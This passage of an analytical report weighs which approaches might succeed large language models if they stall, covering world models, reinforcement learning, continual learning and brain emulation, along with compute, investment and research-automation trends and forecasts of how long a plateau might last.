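Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known example. *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small by LLM standards, that learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot control data. The resulting system completed 65 to 80 percent of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects, using robot arms in two laboratories where Meta had collected no training data. Like the teenager, it learned from a great deal of watching followed by a little practice. But a million hours is about eleven times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake, and the robots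 were moving objects in controlled laboratories.

Progress on similar tasks has been quick since then. *LeWAM* (Balestriero 2026) describes a JEPA that learns its representation, its predictions and its choice of actions together instead of in stages. Its success rate was 89.7 percent on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6 percent for earlier JEPAs, but only 46.2 percent on tasks that take many steps, up from 10.9 percent. In the same month, LeCun and four colleagues, including Balestriero, proposed a hierarchy of JEPAs to deal with long tasks. The top level predicts far ahead in coarse terms, and each of its predictions becomes a goal for the level below. LeCun hopes that the same approach will eventually plan abstract work such as launching a product, but nobody has demonstrated that.

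AMI Labs is still doing research and has announced no product or date, one of its founders said, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. Another type of world model is already in use. World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sells one that generates three-dimensional scenes people can explore, and car companies train driving systems inside simulated worlds. These tools are useful, but they are no closer than V-JEPA 2 to general intelligence.

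### Learning by trial and error

Richard Sutton and David Silver want to build AI mainly with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions, and Silver's company aims to reach superintelligence this way. LLM developers also use reinforcement learning, but as a final stage, after training a network on an enormous amount of human text.

The central difficulty is that rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a solution in the 1980s called temporal difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from each situation *s*. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects the earlier estimate:

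V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)].

The term in brackets measures how surprising the step was, and α controls how far one surprise shifts the estimate. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent, and one move later at 70 percent. With α at 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52 percent, so it learns before the game ends. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system works in much the same way, which is one reason Sutton's supporters think he is on the right track.

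The most impressive results came from DeepMind's game-playing programs, whose history appears in Znews' *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây*. AlphaGo started from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, received no human examples, only the rules of Go, and began with random moves. After three days of playing against itself, it beat the earlier program 100 games to none. AlphaZero mastered chess the same way in about four hours, and MuZero mastered board games and some video games without being given the rules.

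This is hard to carry over to the real world. A program that plays Go at random wins some of its games against itself, but an agent that ran a hospital by making random decisions would never have a success to learn from. LLMs avoid the problem because pretraining makes many of their first attempts sensible.

Silver's startup, Ineffable Intelligence, has hired several of the researchers who worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts its valuation at $5 billion, but the company has not shown a system. Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview on Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is so much more complex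 than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and must be updated continually. Sutton puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Their goal is a network of a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a brain. That would be a remarkable machine, and so far it is only a target. (Sequoia Capital is an investment firm, and its interviewers did not press them hard.)

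### Learning that does not stop

Sutton and Javed's objection to frozen models points to a problem that almost every rival to LLMs also has to solve. An LLM's parameters stay fixed after training because changing them to teach something new tends to damage what the model already knows, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the aim as making few errors on all the tasks so far after each new task, without full access to the old data.

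One well-known method, elastic weight consolidation, protects the parameters that matter most to old skills. When the network learns a new task, training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value that parameter i had before, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on that parameter. The network can change unimportant parameters freely but is penalized for changing important ones. The constant λ sets how much the old tasks count. The network forgets them if λ is too low and cannot learn the new task if λ is too high. This trade-off gets harder as tasks accumulate, because more parameters become important.

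A simpler method is to mix a few old examples in with the new ones. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which models of up to 10 billion parameters learned from new collections of text this way and lost almost nothing. But in other experiments, when researchers trained models on a series of specialised tasks, the models' reasoning and reading comprehension declined, and between 1 and 7 billion parameters the larger models declined more.

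Developers can also leave the parameters alone and store what the system learns elsewhere, such as in notes or a library of small programs it wrote for earlier jobs. AI agents already do this. An agent can then look up what it did before, but that practice has not made it more skilled.

Two experiments from November 2026 show how far direct changes to the parameters have come. In one, Georgia Tech researchers invented news for the years 2030 to 2035, including elections and typhoons, and taught it to existing models through articles and quizzes that another LLM wrote. With their method, Synapse, the models answered questions about these events more accurately than with rival methods, by 79 percent to 54 percent for one model, according to Inc. Russia. Synapse was less reliable than a simple database search for exact figures such as wind speeds. It adds facts, which is the easier half of the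 problem.

In the other experiment, the model came closer to gaining a skill. A team from the University of Illinois and five other universities gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own parameters, with the usual training tools switched off. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the model's best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Each session started from the original model, so the gains did not build on each other, as they would need to in continual learning. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves.

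Whether an LLM could ever become a good continual learner is disputed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system trained by imitation will not turn into one. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that LLMs have long been trained by reward as well as by imitation, and that the real obstacle is commercial. A company that releases a new model every few months gains little from one that learns on the job, since each customer would need a separate copy, which would have to start learning again with every upgrade. That would change in a stall, when a model might stay in use for years.

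Another commenter pointed out that an AI that learns slowly may be useless. Someone who needs ten demonstrations to learn a task is a good employee, but an AI that needs a thousand is not worth the trouble. Copies of the AI could pool their experience, as Waymo's cars do, but this would help much more with tasks that thousands of customers share than with work specific to one office. Learning from few examples, as humans do, matters most for that kind of work, because no amount of computing power can create more examples of how a particular firm works.

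Sutskever's company, SSI, may be working on the same problem. He has described the present as a new "age of research", but SSI has not disclosed its architecture or training methods, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. In August 2026 investors hinted that its first model was close, speculation that Globes discussed in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A rumour at the time credited an unnamed smaller laboratory with a breakthrough in continual learning. No launch had been reported by early December, so SSI's approach is very weak evidence until someone outside the company can test it.

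### Networks combined with rules

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need help from symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. The rules of long multiplication, for example, work for numbers of any length. A neural network that learns multiplication from examples tends to do well on numbers like those it was trained on but fail on much longer ones. A neurosymbolic system combines the two, using the neural network for perception and guesses and the symbolic program for exact reasoning.

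DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a language model with a symbolic program that draws every conclusion it can from the facts of a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests adding a point or a line to the diagram, and the symbolic program tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, close to the standard of a gold medallist. The language model didn't have to be reliable, because the symbolic program checked everything.

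LLMs have since absorbed much of this idea. They write and run programs when they need exact answers, and they put proofs into formal languages that a computer can check. Marcus's supporters can fairly call that a success for his view. But it also means that if LLMs stalled, they would do so with symbolic tools already available, so the remaining proposal has to go deeper, for example by putting explicit rules inside the model's own reasoning. Nobody has shown that this gives more general ability. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known argument against this approach, Sutton wrote that over the history of AI, general methods that exploit more computing power have usually beaten attempts to build in human ideas about thinking.

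### Copying the brain

Whole-brain emulation requires researchers to record what neurons do, map how they are connected, and run the result on a computer. It does not depend on a theory of learning. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes substantial progress on all three requirements since 2008.

Mapping has advanced furthest. A laboratory preserves a brain after death, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photographs each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. By September 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams of several adult fruit flies and were proofreading maps of the whole brains of young zebrafish. The cost of mapping had fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 for the zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping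 the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher, since the neurons of mammals are larger and harder to trace.

Recording neural activity is the weakest part. Scientists can follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, but no method has captured every signal from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal. A wiring diagram alone does not show how strong each connection is, and it leaves out chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details matter. Simulations roughly the size of a human brain have already run on large clusters of AI chips, but they used very simplified neurons and lacked the data needed to behave like a human brain.

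The worm *C. elegans* gives reason for caution about brain emulation. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but almost forty years later, models of the worm could reproduce only some of its behaviours. A defender of emulation can answer that very few people were trying. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

Sarma and colleagues include emulation among the routes to AGI because its bottlenecks differ from those of machine learning, so a stall in one need not hold up the other. They cite a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that put the chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064 at about 50 percent. That estimate predates most of the progress in brain mapping. An emulation would start at human level, but its owners could copy it and speed it up, which might be enough for ASI on the DeepMind test.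 They could also run experiments on it that are impossible on a living brain, and perhaps find out how it learns so efficiently.

### Running evolution again

Programmers could also repeat what evolution did by simulating a population of creatures with nervous systems and letting the most successful reproduce, with small random changes, over a great many generations. This would require no understanding of intelligence, but it would take an enormous amount of computing power. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that the nervous systems of animals had performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. All the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could do about 3 × 10²² operations a second, so they would need about 100 billion years to do that many. Even if chips reached the Landauer limit, they would need nearly 300,000 years with the same power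 supply.

A literal rerun is therefore impractical. But evolution was a very inefficient way to produce intelligence. Most of those 10⁴¹ operations took place in creatures such as insects, and most of the selection was for traits like disease resistance. A programmer could reward intelligence directly and start from networks that can already learn. If such shortcuts saved a factor of ten billion, today's chips could finish in ten years, but nobody knows how much they would save.

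Guided evolution already works on small problems. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an LLM proposes changes to a program, a test scores every version, and the best versions go on to the next round. The LLM makes educated guesses instead of random mutations, which saves a lot of work. AlphaEvolve's results include faster ways of multiplying matrices and improvements to chip circuits, according to Genewein and colleagues. But AlphaEvolve depends on an automatic score, and there is no quick one for general intelligence.

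### How recent an ancestor?

These proposals differ greatly in how much of present-day AI they would throw away. Scott Alexander makes this the central question of *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, where he treats the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks appeared in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. All of today's chatbots share a very recent ancestor. He argues that people who say AGI needs a new paradigm should say which ancestor it will share with LLMs, because a recent one leaves much less to invent.

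Alexander expects any replacement to branch off no earlier than deep learning. He reasons that the brain is a neural network and that deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate its learning on a computer. The leading critics of LLMs mostly agree, since LeCun's alternative is a form of deep learning and Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. The candidates fit on the tree roughly as follows.

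| Candidate | Latest milestone shared with LLMs | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM that keeps learning | Reasoning models, 2024 | Parameters that change safely after release |
| JEPA world models | The transformer, 2017, which V-JEPA uses | Predicting representations of the world instead of words |
| Learning from reward alone | Deep learning, about 2010 | No human text to start from |
| Networks combined with rules | Deep learning, about 2010, or later | Explicit rules inside the model's reasoning |
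| Brain emulation | Neural networks, 1950s, as a general idea | Nearly everything |

The tree gives reason to doubt the vague claim that a "new paradigm" must be far away. If LeCun is right, much of the software, hardware and expertise that produced LLMs would carry over to their successor. But a successor with a recent ancestor could still take a long time to arrive, because even a small invention can be hard to make, as the 17 years between *Perceptrons* and backpropagation showed.

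### Ideas already on the shelf

Alexander also argues that no leading laboratory will risk its best computers on something else while LLMs still improve with scale. If scaling stopped working, he predicts a few months of confusion while the laboratories looked over the proposals they "already have lying around" and tried them. Progress would then resume from where it had stopped. He adds that the successor would not need another long build-up, because the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly to scaling up, which developers have now done.

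Genewein and colleagues also expect new paradigms to arrive in response to a ceiling, but their distinction between evolutions of the current paradigm and true shifts is a problem for Alexander. Evolutions such as continual learning and much larger working memories have big research communities with access to the strongest models. Most of the ideas the laboratories have in reserve are of this type. But a stall begins only when refining LLMs has stopped working, so by then the laboratories would already have tried most of these evolutions. The successor would more likely have to be a true shift, with a completely new architecture or training procedure. Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict such shifts or their effects.

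Some of their examples of possible shifts are already under study, so the search for a replacement would not start from nothing. They mention pretraining by reward and explicit world models, which are close to what Silver and LeCun are building, as well as analogue computing and chips that imitate the brain's electrical spikes. The last two would fit Alexander's picture badly, because tens of millions of existing AI chips would be little help to a method that needed a different kind of chip.

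According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Tim Genewein wrote in November 2026 that researchers still disagree about whether better versions of existing designs can fix the weaknesses of LLMs or whether something fundamentally new is needed. He listed continual learning, modelling the world, making decisions and forming really new concepts among those weaknesses. Yudkowsky and Soares point to how quickly old limits have fallen. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that people used to say LLMs could only think in a single pass, before reasoning models proved them wrong. But reasoning models were an improvement to LLMs, and a stall would mean that such improvements had run out.

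Alexander's claim that progress would pick up where LLMs left off is also doubtful. V-JEPA 2, a world model, can place a cup on a table but cannot hold a conversation. A world model that replaced LLMs would first have to catch up with them in everything they learned from text. It might do that quickly by learning from the same text or from LLMs themselves, or it might stay below their level for years while investors wondered whether it would ever pass them.

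### One obstacle for all of them

The sceptic's main point is that no rival has come close to matching LLMs in general ability. AlphaZero plays board games, V-JEPA 2 moves objects and Waymo's system drives. Each is better than an LLM at its own job and useless at nearly everything else. Sceptics can argue that LLMs became general because they learned from text, which covers almost every subject, and that any method that doesn't use text loses the best source of generality anyone has found.

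Supporters of the rivals reply that a new method can look weak until someone scales it up, as neural networks did before AlexNet. That is true, but most methods that look weak really are weak. Nobody can tell in advance whether JEPA is an exception, and the quickest way to find out would be to train a JEPA model with as much computing power as a leading LLM.

A more serious worry is that the same obstacle might stop all the rivals. Most of them are neural networks that learn by small adjustments from a great many examples. If that is why machines generalise worse than people, training on video or rewards instead of words will not solve the problem. LLMs, reward learners and simulated evolution also all struggle with work that nobody can score automatically. Having many research programmes is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Suppose five methods each have a 20 percent chance of leading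 to ASI. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). But suppose there is a 50 percent chance of an obstacle that defeats all five, and that without it each has an independent 40 percent chance. Each method still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 46 percent.

If one obstacle blocked every kind of machine learning, brain emulation would be the route most likely to avoid it, because a good enough copy of a brain would learn as efficiently as a person whether or not anyone understood why. Emulation has serious obstacles of its own in scanning, recording and cost, but there is no particular reason to expect these to coincide with the failure of machine learning. However, fewer than 500 people now work directly on emulation.

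## Would research keep its pace after a stall?

Any successor to LLMs would need computing power, money and researchers. All three have grown quickly because LLMs kept improving, and each success attracted the investment that paid for the next model. A stall would interrupt that cycle, so the pace of progress in the 2020s is a poor guide to how quickly anyone would develop a successor.

### What drives progress now

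Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three factors. Better chips have increased computing per dollar by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the last decade. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same job to about a third each year. Multiplied together, these come to 11.25, which they round down to 10. The figures are uncertain, especially the one for algorithms. By another estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold each year, which would double the total.

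Chips and spending together give growth of about 3.75 times a year, close to the 4.1 times a year that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for the computing used to train notable models since 2010. Part of the growth in training computing came from longer runs. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading LLMs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on the current trend developers will reach that length around 2027.

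Growth in chip sales has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, because agents depend heavily on memory, which Nvidia's newer chips handle much better. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* explains that this faster growth is unlikely to last, because one of those newer chips can serve about eight times as many agents as its predecessor, while the next upgrade should bring a gain of only about 2.2 times.

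### The limits expected around 2030

Growth would have to slow even if LLMs never stalled. In an article updated in October 2026, 80,000 Hours expects shortages of chips, power and researchers between 2028 and 2032.

The shortage of chips is the hardest to avoid. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes all the leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20 percent a year from 2029. Chips also become about 30 percent more efficient each year, so computing power for AI would grow by about 50 percent a year. Recently it has grown three- to fivefold a year. In the Europe 2031 forecast, which builds on the one in AI 2027, growth is only 25 percent a year by 2031.

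Whether power will limit growth is more disputed. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use 4 percent or more of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold expansion would use 40 percent or more. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the United States can build enough power, and that ASML will be the main constraint by 2030. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

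Text is running short too. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations would ideally need 400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held only about 240 trillion before 2023, most of them in pages that developers prefer to filter out.

Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress takes an ever larger workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and the number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years. The supply of talented people can't keep doubling for long. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in computing power slowed, progress that now takes two years would take three to five, and if growth in the workforce also slowed sharply, it would take five to seven.

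80,000 Hours argues that the yearly chance of AGI will fall if AI has not become good enough to do AI research by about 2028 to 2032. It defines AGI as AI that beats people at almost all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than matching a typical person. A simple model shows why the chance would fall. Suppose that some unknown amount of effective compute is enough for AGI, and that each tenfold increase is equally likely to reach it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers complete one such step each year. If growth slows to 2.25-fold a year, they complete only about a third of a step, so the yearly chance of AGI falls to about a third of its earlier level.

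80,000 Hours gives very rough probabilities for three futures. It puts 40 percent on AI transforming the world within a few years, and 30 percent on progress starting to slow around 2029 but AI still transforming the world before 2036. The remaining 30 percent includes a scenario in which AI becomes excellent at clearly defined tasks but never manages open-ended work, and the world looks fairly normal for decades. The author says these probabilities can move by 25 points depending on the day.

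On these figures, the yearly chance falls less than the argument suggests. If the fast scenario covers 2027 to 2029 and the medium one 2030 to 2035, the yearly chance falls from about 16 percent to about 11 percent. Any large drop comes after 2035, in the scenario that most resembles a stall.

### Ege Erdil's longer estimate

The best-known argument that growth will slow sooner comes from the economics of the industry. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimated that AI would take about 20 years to automate all remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home. He gave it a 30 percent chance of happening within ten years. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

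1. People earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide for work they could do remotely. AI that did all of it would bring in revenue of about that size.
2. If the revenue of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.
3. If it instead kept growing by the same number of dollars each quarter, as it had since early 2023, reaching that level would take centuries.
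4. The likeliest path lies in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent every time revenue doubles.

Erdil compares the slowdown to that of the internet industry. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, or about ten times. In the 25 years after the crash of 2000, it doubled at most twice more, adjusted for inflation.

He also expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces, though perhaps only at first. He calculates that, at present rates of improvement, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years. His assumption about AI's computing needs is cautious for work that AI already does cheaply, but he expects open-ended work to be far more expensive.

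The slowdown has not shown up in the revenue of the leading AI companies. 80,000 Hours reports that this revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5 times so far in 2026, to about $100 billion a year. This growth is a strong reason to doubt Erdil's date if LLMs keep improving, but his forecast might be too optimistic if progress stalls. 80,000 Hours expects that once AI had taken over every task it could do, revenue would stop growing. Free models would then catch up with the best commercial ones and reduce AI companies' profits, leaving less money for research.

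### Progress without growing budgets

Suppose LLMs stall, spending on AI hardware stops growing, and the yearly gain from algorithms halves from 3-fold to 1.5-fold because laboratories hire fewer people. If chips keep improving 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold a year (1.5 × 1.5), or about 3,300-fold in a decade. At the old rate of tenfold a year, the same growth would take three and a half years.

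| After the stall | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over ten years | Time needed at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 times | 10 billion times | 10 years |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | 3.4 million times | 6.5 years |
| Spending stops growing and algorithmic gains fall to 1.5 | 2.25 times | 3,300 times | 3.5 years |
| Only chips improve | 1.5 times | 58 times | 1.8 years |

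A decade of slow growth would thus match a few years of growth during the boom. A lasting 90 percent cut in budgets would set the industry back by less than three years, because growth of 2.25 times a year makes up a factor of ten in that time.

The assumption that algorithms keep improving 1.5-fold a year may be too generous, since ideas get harder to find. Suppose each threefold gain requires doubling the total research ever done on the problem, and the workforce has been doubling every year. Past research then adds up to two years of work by the present staff. If the staff stopped growing, the next three such gains would take two, four and eight years. Over ten years algorithms would improve about 17-fold instead of 58-fold, and effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold, equal to three years of growth at the old rate instead of three and a half.

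Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on computing power. Erdil expects algorithmic progress to slow if growth in computing power slows, because researchers need large experiments to find improvements, and many of the best improvements only work at large scale. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, argues that there is a good chance algorithms could keep improving quickly without more chips if AI did the research. The disagreement would matter less during a plateau, because companies that had stopped training ever-larger LLMs would have spare computing power for experiments.

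A more basic problem is that, in a stall, more effective compute no longer makes LLMs generally more capable. It would still make existing AI cheaper, which might keep customers paying. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even without growth in spending, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. More effective compute would also let researchers run more and larger experiments on other methods. But many algorithmic gains are refinements of the transformer and might not carry over to a different design, while gains from better chips would carry over to anything that runs on similar hardware.

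Researchers might also turn away from general intelligence. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that better chips and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in computing power. It expected researchers to turn to methods for particular applications, such as AlphaFold, which did not need record amounts of computing. Such methods could be very useful without bringing the field any closer to ASI.

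### Investors who leave and chips that stay

A stall might do the most damage by discouraging investors. Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, which argues that scaling can continue until 2030, lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons it might not. The boom now relies on more than the profits of big technology companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had borrowed more than $100 billion by late April. Companies that borrow to build have to cut back quickly when lenders lose confidence.

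Large projects are also slow to restart. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that bigger data centres take longer to build, and that uncertain investors prefer to expand in steps, checking the returns on each before paying for the next. After a stall, they would have little reason to pay for another step until someone demonstrated a method that worked.

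Laboratories would shrink, but probably not to the size they were when researchers made the discoveries behind LLMs. If the number of machine learning papers kept doubling every two years from 2017, when the transformer appeared, to 2026, it grew about 22-fold. Even if nine-tenths of the researchers then left, about twice as many would remain as in 2017, assuming their number grew as fast as the number of papers. But they would face harder problems, because earlier researchers would already have found the easier improvements.

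The chips would remain as well. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* uses the word "overhang" for resources that exist before a new technology can use them. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were in digital form. Much of the speed of the LLM boom came from redirecting these resources. Since early 2022, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold, so the overhang after a stall would be much larger.

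Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to 80,000 Hours' figures. A thousandth of the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could do that many in about a week at their rated speed, or a few weeks in practice. A group with a promising idea would not have to wait for a new data centre to test it at that scale. It might not need a leading laboratory's permission either, since Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories.

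More chips would keep arriving for a while after funding stopped. The Dwarkesh Podcast put the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $600 billion, part of it for computing power that will come online in later years. Chips also stay useful for longer than many people expected. In April 2026, renting an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, cost about 30 percent more than it had the previous November. That price reflects a shortage and would probably fall in a stall, which would help a small team that wanted to rent thousands of them.

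But old chips wear out, and newer ones use less power for the same work. Many chips would also still be running existing models for paying customers. The overhang would therefore help most in the first years of a plateau. If the successor took longer to find, fewer people would be looking for it and the chips would be ageing.

### Could stalled models help find their successor?

After a stall, researchers would still have AI that is good at parts of AI research, which is the biggest difference from earlier stalls. Whether this would shorten the plateau depends on which parts of the research the AI does well.

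The most direct test is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. One paper was about controlling the personas that LLMs take on, and the other about detecting when the data fed to a model for tables has drifted beyond what the model can handle. The researchers gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each team's research question, without the paper or any hints, along with six days, $3,000 of AI use and rented chips. The teams then reviewed the agent's results as they would any conference submission.

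They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Most of the researchers' colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in endless errors. The agents' first ideas were also close to those the human authors had started with.

They lacked judgement. They tried their most ambitious idea first, tested it on a small or made-up dataset, and dropped it when the result disappointed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both ended with more than half of their AI budget unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but they responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the study. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol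 Ultra failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and stronger models have come out since. Still, finding a new paradigm requires staying with a risky idea through early failures and recognising when an approach is hopeless, and the agents did both badly. An agent of this kind would have given up within hours on neural networks, which looked hopeless for many years.

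The AI reviewers' criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI judge of research could be used to train AI systems to do better research, by rewarding them for good work. But both papers were bad, so it's unclear whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks that AI's help with research will run into diminishing returns. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, or about 7 percent more for each doubling of token use. He also finds that running more agents in parallel speeds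 up work on many problems but helps much less on hard ones.

Naam argues mainly against the idea of a runaway explosion, which a stall would rule out for LLMs anyway. Much smaller gains could still end a plateau sooner. If stalled models permanently made each researcher 1.6 times as productive, a laboratory could lose more than a third of its staff and still do as much work.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more worried about which kind of work AI speeds up. He argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will make the industry extremely good at "hill climbing", or improving a known score step by step, and may not bring the paradigm shifts needed for things like continual learning or world models. He draws on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

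1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's working time. If AI makes coding 4 times faster, the whole job goes 1.6 times faster. If AI makes coding 20 times faster, the job goes only 1.9 times faster. It can never go more than twice as fast, because the other half, which would include choosing problems, waiting for experiments and deciding what the results mean, still takes as long as before.

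The evidence on the other side is strongest in mathematics. In 2026, AI solved some problems that experts had been unable to solve for decades, so it can find ideas that people missed. One AI proof settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged AI's help rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial part of the research.

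Engineering has sped up as well. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's staff put their coding speedup at 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, estimates that AI has made coders at AI companies about twice as productive. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

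In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run thousands of chips together. He also finds it reasonable to predict that AI will automate the design of pretraining for today's kind of model in two to three years, though he does not expect the resulting models to be very different in nature. He thinks good ideas are becoming more valuable than good execution. That would help in a plateau, because a small team with an unfashionable method currently needs skilled engineers to test it at scale, and most of those engineers work for the large laboratories. If AI did that engineering, many more ideas could get a fair trial.

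If LLMs stalled in 2027, researchers would have assistants much like those that failed the NeurIPS test. If they stalled in 2032, the assistants might be able to manage a research project, in which case a later stall would tend to bring a shorter plateau.

The pace of research would also depend on whether a computer could score candidate successors to today's approaches. Parts of AI research can be checked automatically, as mathematical proofs can, since a program can measure how well a new design learns from a fixed amount of data. AI agents could try thousands of designs overnight and keep the best. Erdil observes that many important improvements are useless at small scale, which is a serious difficulty for this plan because small tests would reject a design as important as the transformer along with the failures. Larger tests would catch more of these improvements, and a world with tens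 of millions of underused chips could run many such tests.

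## What would a long plateau tell us about the date?

Suppose that LLMs stall at the end of 2026 and that by the end of 2046 nobody has found a successor. It would then be reasonable to think that a breakthrough in any given year was much less likely than people had thought in 2026. It would still be very hard to predict when one would come.

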